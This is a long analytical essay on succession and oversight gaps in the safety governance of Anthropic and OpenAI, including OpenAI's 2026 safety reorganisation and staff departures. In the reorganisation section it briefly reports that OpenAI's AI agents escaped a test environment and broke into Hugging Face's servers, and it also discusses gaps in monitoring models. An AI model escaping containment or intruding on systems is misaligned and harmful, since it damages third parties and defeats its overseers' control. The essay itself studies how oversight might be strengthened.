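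In the little over four months before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, the trust gained two members and apparently lost one. When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment in July, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a law and policy expert, was still a trustee, but he was not on the October list. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported Stubbs's appointment on 21 October.

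If each term runs from the date of appointment, Bernanke's would end in July 2027 and Stubbs's in October, so the trustees' terms would be staggered in practice. But one-year terms are short, and trustees have to please the colleagues who vote on their renewal. If a simple majority decides, three trustees who agree could replace the other two within a year.

The four trustees can also split two to two on choosing a new trustee. Anthropic has not published a rule for breaking such a tie or for choosing trustees if every seat is vacant.

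Anthropic announces at least some departures. When Cuéllar joined, it also reported that founding members Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson had concluded their terms. "Concluded" could describe a trustee who chose not to continue or one whose colleagues voted against renewal, so the wording would not satisfy the listed-company rule on auditors.

New trustees also need a way to learn the work. Since April 2026, Anthropic has had to brief the trust regularly on its models, test results and safeguards. These briefings help newcomers catch up, but they come from the company the trust oversees. The trust also gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, which can balance Anthropic's account if the trustees know enough to see when they need a review.

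### How an empty board seat shifts power

The trust's main power is to choose most of Anthropic's directors. Before the share sale, the trust controlled four of the board's seven seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. One of the trust's four seats was empty in early October.

A single vacancy moved the deciding vote from the trust's directors to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had the casting vote in a tie. With one of their four seats empty, the trust's directors could at best tie with the other three directors, two of whom were Amodei and his sister Daniela. If the trust had filled the fourth seat, its directors could have won by four to three.

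The trust can end this problem by choosing a director. The president and Senate left the Merit Systems Protection Board without a quorum for five years partly because the delay did them little harm. The trust, by contrast, weakens itself by leaving a board seat empty, so it has a strong reason to fill it. But the seat was still empty in late October, and loops expected Anthropic to amend its charter again before the listing, so the casting vote may have changed.

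The listed company's arrangements add a check on the trust. One of the trust's four directors is "designated". If the trust nominates this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网. The trust controls three of the seven seats on its own, but needs the committee's acceptance or the employees' support for the fourth, which gives it a majority. This process seems to be how founders and employees could together overrule the trust, as Mowshowitz concluded they could from the filing.

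Much then depends on who sits on the nominating committee. In its share-sale filing, Anthropic describes itself as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which let such companies choose board candidates without leaving the decision to independent directors. If Anthropic uses that exemption, its executives could help decide whether to challenge the trust's choice.

Anthropic has planned more carefully for the departure of its founders than for that of its RSO. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes, which lets them elect the other three directors. If they can't form a majority among themselves, those votes are cast the way ordinary shareholders vote. Anthropic could likewise decide in advance who would take over the power to approve a Risk Report if the RSO left.

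### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI last updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The framework's rules on the Safety Advisory Group still matter because, in its newer Frontier Governance Framework from May 2026, OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how it decides on releases.

OpenAI gives the group the final say on whether the framework covers a model in unclear cases. The group also approves the descriptions of how a model could cause severe harm, assesses whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. It can ask for more tests or an outside expert's opinion. The company's leadership then decides on the release.

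The chair "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG", and the framework has no quorum or voting rule, so the group can make a recommendation with eight members, two, or only the chair. In the invented company, a chief executive who wanted a friendly committee had to win over a majority of its members, whereas OpenAI's leadership appoints the chair and needs to win over only that person.

The chair's power lets one person settle a disagreement quickly and makes it clear who was responsible. OpenAI also expects the chair to rotate, so after a few years several people should have done the job. Any still at the company could step in if the current chair left.

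But the framework doesn't name a stand-in for the chair, whose absence would be worst in an emergency. If a severe risk develops quickly, OpenAI can ask the group for an urgent review, and the chair is supposed to coordinate the immediate response with the leadership. OpenAI does allow a substitute for the chief executive, since it defines "leadership" as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. It has no rule against designating the head of research, or even a member of the group, who would then decide on advice they had helped write.

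The framework doesn't state whether members' one-year terms end on the same date. If they do, the leadership could replace the whole group at once. Staggered terms would probably keep some experienced members in the group, but the leadership could still replace everyone within a year. The framework also doesn't protect members from dismissal during a term. Members can't delay a release by staying away, because the leadership may decide without them.

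### What OpenAI writes down

OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, but does not require a record of dissenting views. If the chair recommended a release against the advice of every other member, the record could satisfy the framework without mentioning the disagreement. A successor reading it could then think the recommendation was unanimous.

Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits on sensitive information. This spreads knowledge beyond the group, and a researcher might notice if the recommendation doesn't fit the results. The summary helps a successor less, since it probably leaves out the arguments the group rejected.

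The reports the group receives would be more useful in a handover. For a model with dangerous abilities, staff must list the ways it could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each one, the evidence that they work, the remaining risk and notable limits of the information. This covers much of the "known weak evidence" part of the handover file described earlier.

OpenAI addresses this point best in its newer framework, which commits the company to writing down why it accepts a model's remaining risk, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification "may no longer hold". In the earlier example, an officer planned to run a trial with 150 people if a later model scored above 35% on a test, but never recorded the plan. Under OpenAI's rule, that condition should appear next to the approval, where a new reviewer would find it.

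OpenAI wrote this framework mainly to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU, so staff may write the justification with regulators in mind. They could list broad conditions, such as a major change in the model's abilities, instead of a number a successor could check. The commitment is still more specific than anything Anthropic promises about recording the RSO's judgment.

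### Who can rewrite the rules

The protection a rule gives also depends on who can change it. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the company's policy after consulting the trust. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership decides. The leadership can therefore change the group's term lengths, its membership rules or the chair's powers.

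Where the rules protecting oversight members are written matters for the same reason that staggered corporate boards work better in a charter than in bylaws. If OpenAI lengthened members' terms to three years and protected them from dismissal, but left those rules in the current framework, the leadership could repeal them when they became inconvenient. The board can reverse the leadership's decisions, so it could stop the repeal, but only if it noticed and acted.

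More people can propose updates to the Frontier Governance Framework, as described earlier. OpenAI's legal department runs the process. The company presents important changes to the Safety and Security Committee and the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", which is weaker than requiring their approval.

OpenAI's rules on Safety Advisory Group membership appear to have changed little between the first Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, and the 2025 version. Of the 12 key changes OpenAI lists, one clarifies the group's role, but none adds a deputy, a quorum or a procedure for vacancies.

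Another of the 12 changes gave lower priority to safety drills, because OpenAI preferred continuous attempts to break its own safeguards. Those attempts may well be better at finding technical weaknesses, but drills also test the organisation. Rehearsing an urgent decision while the chair is on holiday shows whether anyone else has the authority and access to act.

### The board behind the committee

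OpenAI's strongest check is the power its framework gives the full board to reverse a decision or order a different course. The Safety and Security Committee can examine decisions and demand reports, but it doesn't have that power. Neither of OpenAI's frameworks sets the committee's size, quorum or members' terms.

A board can lose a power like this when the directors who use it leave. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, and he returned four days later under pressure from employees and investors. Most of the directors who had removed him then left (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). People still dispute exactly what happened inside the company.

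Stopping a release is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive and would probably provoke less resistance. The episode is still a reason to doubt that a board can rely on its formal powers. The next directors would know that their predecessors lost their seats within days of using the strongest of those powers, and some may hesitate to use even the weaker ones.

### The two companies compared

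The table rates each mechanism as "stated", "partly" or "not in the text". No entry qualifies as "stated".

| Mechanism | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named deputy | Partly: a second person can receive complaints, but nobody can approve in the RSO's place | Not in the text for the SAG or its chair |
| Staggered terms | Partly: trustees serve one-year terms, with no published stagger; the RSO has no term | Partly: SAG members serve one-year terms, with no published stagger |
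| Quorum and recorded dissent | Partly: no quorum, but internal feedback goes to the board and the trust | Partly: no quorum, and leadership can decide without the SAG; OpenAI documents the SAG's reasoning, but not necessarily disagreement |
| Handover briefing | Not in the text, though Risk Reports cover some of the same matter | Not in the text, though written justifications cover some of the same matter |
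| Role-combination limit | Partly: outside reviewers and trustees must be financially independent; the RSO has no limit | Not in the text |
| Change-of-holder notice | Not in the text | Not in the text |

Anthropic has more entries marked "partly" than OpenAI, but it would not necessarily cope better with a departure. Several of its entries concern the trust or outside reviewers, and the power to approve a Risk Report still depends on two people, so an empty post is more likely to stop Anthropic from acting. OpenAI has fewer protections for its committee and could more easily continue without it, so a vacancy is more likely to leave the company acting without review.

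The companies could fill the largest gaps with short additions. Anthropic could have its board appoint a deputy RSO and record each change of officer in the changelog. It revised its policy five times between February and July 2026 and could have provided for a deputy in any of those revisions. OpenAI could require a minimum number of members for a recommendation to release a model, and send any dissent to the Safety and Security Committee.

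### Rules that the public cannot see

A company may still have a rule marked "Not in the text." For example, Anthropic may have an internal succession plan for the RSO, and the Safety Advisory Group may follow a customary quorum.

Both companies also have unpublished governing documents. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as a public summary of the framework it maintains for the EU's Code of Practice. The full version may name the executive who monitors severe risks and specify who takes over in their absence. Anthropic handles legal requirements that go beyond its Responsible Scaling Policy in separate documents, which may also assign duties.

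Companies sometimes publish a policy only after issuing it internally. Anthropic issued a new internal policy on reporting noncompliance in February 2026 and posted it publicly on 24 March. The policy expanded the channels for complaints and let staff ask informally whether something might be a breach. Until it was published, anyone relying on Anthropic's public documents would have underestimated the protection employees had.

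Anthropic has explained that a large enough majority of shareholders can change its trust without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority rises as the trust gains power. loops found no provision for this in the company's certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. Someone who had read only the certificate could have wrongly concluded that shareholders needed the trustees' consent to change the trust.

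Securities filings may not close these gaps. Investors need to know who elects the directors, and Anthropic's filing describes that in detail. They have less reason to ask who would approve a Risk Report if the RSO resigned. The trust doesn't have to make public filings, according to loops, so its rules on vacancies could stay private even though the company's shares now trade on Nasdaq.

An internal rule can work when an officer leaves even if the public doesn't know about it, as long as the deputy, the board and the launch team do. A company may also have good reasons not to publish the names of people with access to its most sensitive safeguards.

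But outsiders can't hold a company to a rule they have never seen, and the company can drop it without a changelog entry. An employee who objects to an improvised replacement also has a stronger case if the company has publicly promised a different procedure. Each company could publish the rule without names. It would need to state only that a deputy exists, who appoints them and which decisions they can make.

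## OpenAI's safety reorganization of 2026 as a test of the mechanisms

OpenAI has replaced so many safety leaders since 2024 that outsiders can see roughly how it handles a change, though it may have unpublished rules for doing so. In the summer of 2026 it also reorganised the teams those leaders ran. The six mechanisms would have helped with only some of these events.

### Heads of preparedness since 2023

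OpenAI created its Preparedness team in 2023 to study catastrophic risks from its models. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI made the team responsible for research, testing and forecasting, and for combining the results in regular reports to the Safety Advisory Group.

| Period | Head of preparedness | How the period ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Madry | OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning |
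| July 2024 to March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | He joined a team working on healthcare |
| March 2025 to February 2026 | No permanent head | OpenAI appointed Dylan Scandinaro |
| From February 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | At the end of July, according to the Financial Times, OpenAI broke up the team |

OpenAI did not publicly announce that Madry or Candela had left the post. The newsletter Obsolete reported in April 2025 that Candela had revealed his move on LinkedIn three weeks after making it. A former senior employee told the newsletter that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all", which describes something close to key-person dependence.

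After Candela moved, a spokesperson said that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, had taken over governance. OpenAI advertised the vacancy in late December 2025, about nine months after he left. The new head would earn a base salary of $550,000 and would build threat models, run tests, set risk thresholds and decide when a model needed more safeguards, according to SiliconANGLE. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the models were "starting to present some real challenges" (Fortune, 2025).

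The post had no permanent holder for more than ten months, about a third of the time between the start of 2024 and the end of July 2026. In the invented company, where a search takes four months, the safety officer's post was empty 18% of the time. A UK bank that unexpectedly lost a senior manager would have had 12 weeks to apply for approval of a successor.

### July and August 2026

On 10 July 2026 Wired reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving after a reorganisation that put the safety and research teams under one leader. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), the chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems while the company looked for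 a permanent one. By Stan's count, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

According to aidatumpoint's critical commentary *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, Heidecke was due to stay until the end of July, and Glaese reports to Chen. Chen wrote in his memo that the demands on safety were growing because "we are training models at a much faster cadence". The faster pace could be a reason to bring safety staff closer to the researchers or to keep them apart.

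In the same month, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

On 17 August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the company described the change as streamlining before a share sale, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Constantin was mainly concerned that no single team now saw all the evidence.

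OpenAI replied the next day that it had not disbanded the team. It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, whom it called "our head of safety". OpenAI had not previously named the executive in charge of this work.

### The autumn departures

In the autumn Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, and its Safety and Security Committee. He can observe meetings of the company's board without a vote. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded a research organisation that works on making AI systems act as people intend.

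At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They gave their account in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, another internal body.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had acted within the company's working norms. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. The three wrote that policies for that investigation "were being developed in real time". Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping models' written reasoning readable enough to monitor, and said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to remove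 the access but it had not, and that when she opened a sensitive email by accident, she reported it within minutes.

They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside evaluators lasting access, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI gave no further details. Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, argued that safety researchers should not be free to disclose any technical secret, but that the public needed to know what kind of information was involved, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相*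 (2026). He is right that outsiders cannot judge the dispute without knowing that.

On 3 October David Robinson, who had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen safety reports for 12 launches, explained in *The Atlantic* why he had resigned. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that this no longer worked as AI became more capable. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). OpenAI responded that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

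### Deputies and terms of office

A named deputy would have been most useful in 2025, when the head of preparedness post was empty and it was unclear who had the power to decide. Tejal Patwardhan, who began managing the team's daily work when Candela took over, would have been a natural choice. But a deputy who covers for ten months is effectively the head, so OpenAI would also have needed a deadline for finding a successor.

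A deputy would have changed little in July 2026. OpenAI named Jain when Heidecke's departure became known, about three weeks before Heidecke left. A deputy whom the board had chosen earlier might have been more independent than an interim head picked during a reorganisation. But Chen's memo changed whom the safety teams report to, so a deputy who took over the post would have reported to Glaese, the new boss.

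Fixed terms address the loss of independence. A fixed term with protection from removal might have kept Madry in his post in 2024, or at least made OpenAI explain why it was moving him. It could not have kept Heidecke if he wanted to leave.

Terms of office also do little to keep committee members whose seats depend on their jobs. When OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, its members included Altman, some other directors and five staff members. Within a year, three of the five had left the company or moved to other work, according to Obsolete. The committee probably survived because its outside directors could continue its work, with Zico Kolter as chair from September 2024.

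OpenAI does not name the Safety Advisory Group's members in its framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether Heidecke's exit left a seat vacant. Staggered terms would not have protected the staff who supply the group's evidence, even if every member had stayed. Leadership can keep a committee intact and still change who writes the reports it receives, and the members may not notice that the reports have become less thorough.

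### Dissents and handovers

None of the accounts of 2026 suggests that either committee had too few members to work, so a quorum rule would have made no visible difference. A rule on recorded dissent could have preserved more knowledge. Under such a rule, if Balesni thought that OpenAI was at risk of losing its ability to monitor new models, he could have filed the concern with the Safety and Security Committee and received a written answer while he still worked there. Instead, the committee received a letter from people who had already lost their jobs, in which they mixed their concerns about monitoring with a defence of their own conduct.

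Such a rule would not have protected them from dismissal for breaking confidentiality policies. A company could also get around the rule by treating the evidence attached to a dissent as mishandled information. The rule therefore has to specify who may receive sensitive evidence, including any outside evaluator the company has hired.

Robinson objected to the pace of launches in general, so his complaint would have fit a dissent process no better than the NASA employees' 2025 letter did.

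A handover briefing would have helped more, because several of the people who left had knowledge the company was about to need. OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework. By early October Robinson, who had led the drafting of the current text, had left. Candela, whom a spokesperson described as "really closely involved" in preparing that text, had changed jobs shortly before OpenAI published it in 2025. Whoever rewrites the framework may have to guess why some passages were written as they were.

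Korbak had been dealing directly with METR and had investigated why OpenAI's most advanced models had become harder to monitor. His successor would need to know what METR expected and which explanations he had ruled out.

Korbak was a researcher who did not hold an oversight role, so a handover rule written only for officers would not have covered him. The rule should also cover anyone who deals with an outside evaluator on the company's behalf. A company that dismisses someone for mishandling information will probably be reluctant to let them write a final statement, so their successor would have only the existing file.

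Splitting the Preparedness team among three leaders creates another difficulty, because each needs a different part of the file. A concern about a model that could both find software flaws and act without permission belongs partly to the cyber leader and partly to whoever works on keeping models under control. If nobody receives the whole file, that concern could be left with nobody responsible for it.

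### Combined posts and notices

Of the six mechanisms, a role-combination limit applies most directly to the July merger. A rule that kept anyone who runs research from overseeing safety would have barred Glaese's new post, at least without the board's approval.

The rule would also have to cover reporting lines. As far as the announcements show, Jain holds only a safety post, so a ban on holding two posts would not apply to her. But her teams report to Glaese, who is also responsible for research and reports to the chief research officer. If a safety team wants to delay a training run and a research team objects, Glaese can settle the matter before it reaches Altman or the board. Basel's standard for banks avoids this by having the chief risk officer report directly to the board or its risk committee.

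The early evidence doesn't show that the merger made OpenAI less cautious. On 1 September, Glaese told reporters that a new model called Astra posed a "critical" cybersecurity risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). That finding led to stricter requirements for OpenAI's own research. Someone with both jobs can evidently announce bad news, though the company was under heavy public scrutiny at the time.

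Recusal, as in Christiano's appointment, is another way to handle one person holding two roles. He is also a senior adviser at the US government's centre for testing AI models, and will take no part there in matters involving OpenAI or in any model evaluations. This removes the obvious conflict, but the centre loses his help with evaluations, including those of other companies' models.

The loss of **visibility** is the easiest to establish. The public learned of the changes involving Madry, Candela, Heidecke and the Preparedness team from journalists or a LinkedIn post. If the team changed at the end of July, the Financial Times reported it about 17 days later. A notice due within ten days would have reached a regulator by around 10 August, a few days after OpenAI first said that Astra might be dangerous.

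If a notice rule applied only when a team was disbanded, OpenAI could have avoided it by maintaining that it had not disbanded anything. The rule should apply whenever a duty moves to a different person or a team gets a different boss. A notice listing who was responsible for each kind of risk before and after the change would also have made the dispute over the word "disbanded" less important.

### Powers attached to job titles

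In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI attached some powers to job titles. For example, the heads of preparedness and safety systems are among the officers who may propose updates to the framework. Within three months, one of those two posts had an interim holder and the other may have lost its team.

Jain can presumably use the power of the head of safety systems, unless OpenAI reserves it for a permanent holder. It is less clear who, if anyone, can use the power of the head of preparedness. In its August statement, OpenAI mentioned three research leaders and Jain, but no head of preparedness. If Scandinaro still has the title, the power remains with it, though there may be no team to supply the evidence for a proposal. If OpenAI has abolished the post, the three leaders don't automatically inherit the power.

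The practical damage is small, because enough other people can propose updates. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that Astra prompted OpenAI to start rewriting its other framework in August, so the changes at the top did not stop the company from revising its rules. The company also reviews the Frontier Governance Framework at least once every 12 months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, so by May 2027 it should notice any title that no longer matches a person.

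The power to decide when a model needs more safeguards is more important, and it seems to have changed hands twice between April 2025 and the summer of 2026. In April 2025, a spokesperson told Obsolete that Agarwal was making those decisions as chair of the Safety Advisory Group. The job advertised that December made the head of preparedness responsible for them. Since the summer of 2026, they appear to have belonged to the three leaders and Jain. Each change may have been reasonable, but an employee who wanted to challenge a decision would have needed to know which arrangement applied at the time.

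### Evidence that oversight continued

OpenAI kept applying its rules after the reorganization. On 7 August, about a week after the reported break-up of the team, it said it could not rule out that its Astra model had "critical" cyber capabilities, meaning it could attack well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI slowed Astra's development, as its Preparedness Framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

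A written practice probably helped here. In its May framework, OpenAI explained that it had treated some models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they did, even without direct evidence. A new leader could follow that precedent without knowing how Heidecke or Scandinaro would have judged the case.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. The company also held back its largest planned run, which it restarted on 28 August. By then its staff had tested Astra with expert assessments and a new set of 20 recently disclosed software flaws, because the model might have seen older ones in training. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time and concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough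 for release, with access to its most advanced cyber abilities limited to a group of testers.

At the end of September OpenAI decided not to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). The decision is the strongest evidence that the reorganisation did not disable oversight, because the company gave up a launch less than three months after the merger.

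But it does not show that oversight would work as well under other conditions. Most of the people who had tested models before July were probably still there, so OpenAI had not yet had to rely on what they wrote down. Another failure soon after the Hugging Face incident would also have been very damaging, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to be careful however it was organised. OpenAI did not say in its August and September posts what the Safety Advisory Group had recommended, so outsiders can't tell whether the group stopped anything or merely agreed with the leadership. The test would have been harder if the group had refused something and Altman had opposed the refusal.

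The old structure also left an important gap in monitoring. OpenAI admitted in August that before the incident it had not monitored every training run and test in which models used tools. The company had a separate safety leadership and a Preparedness team at the time, so bringing them back would not by itself close the gap.

OpenAI's new monitoring system sends serious alerts to the safety, security and research teams, which are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A pause therefore does not depend on a single officer being available. However, two of the three teams now share a leader, so they may be less independent than they look.

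### Losing a holder and redesigning a role

Heidecke's departure left a post that someone else could fill, but the merger changed the post itself, because whoever fills it now works for the person in charge of research. A company can change a role this way without dismissing anyone, and most of the six mechanisms assume that the role stays the same. A deputy steps into whatever role management has designed, a fixed term protects a person whose duties may have shrunk, and a handover file is useful only if there is a successor to read it. A role-combination limit and a notice rule can still apply if they cover changes to reporting lines and duties as well as changes of personnel.

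At OpenAI, departures of safety leaders and reorganisations of their teams have tended to come together. The Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, dissolved in May 2024, when both its leaders left. The team that advised on readiness for highly capable AI broke up when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned that October. A departure gives management a convenient moment to reorganise, because the person most likely to object has already gone. Some leaders may also have left because they knew a reorganisation was coming, and public accounts don't settle which came first.

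One remedy would be to require board approval for any change to an oversight role's duties or reporting line while the post is vacant or has an interim holder. Management would give the board a list of every duty with its old and new owners. Under this rule, OpenAI's leadership would have had to explain the merger to the board before Heidecke left, and show who would combine the evidence that the Preparedness team used to bring together.

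Robinson would probably find this insufficient. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he thinks that new rules and laws won't be enough and that the problem is culture. He had led the drafting of OpenAI's own rules, so he knew better than most people how little written rules can do when a company is in a hurry. But the nuclear plants he admires rely on written rules too. The plant described earlier needed the regulator's agreement to run its reactor for more than 10 days with an emergency generator out of service. OpenAI had no comparable limit on how long it could go without a permanent head of preparedness, and the post went without one for more than ten months.

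The main objection to a board veto is that managers must be able to fix a structure that isn't working, and the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring suggest that its old structure needed fixing. After an incident like the one at Hugging Face, waiting for a quarterly board meeting would be dangerous. The rule could let management move people at once and give the board two weeks to confirm or reverse the change. Until the board voted, release decisions would still go through the old reporting lines.
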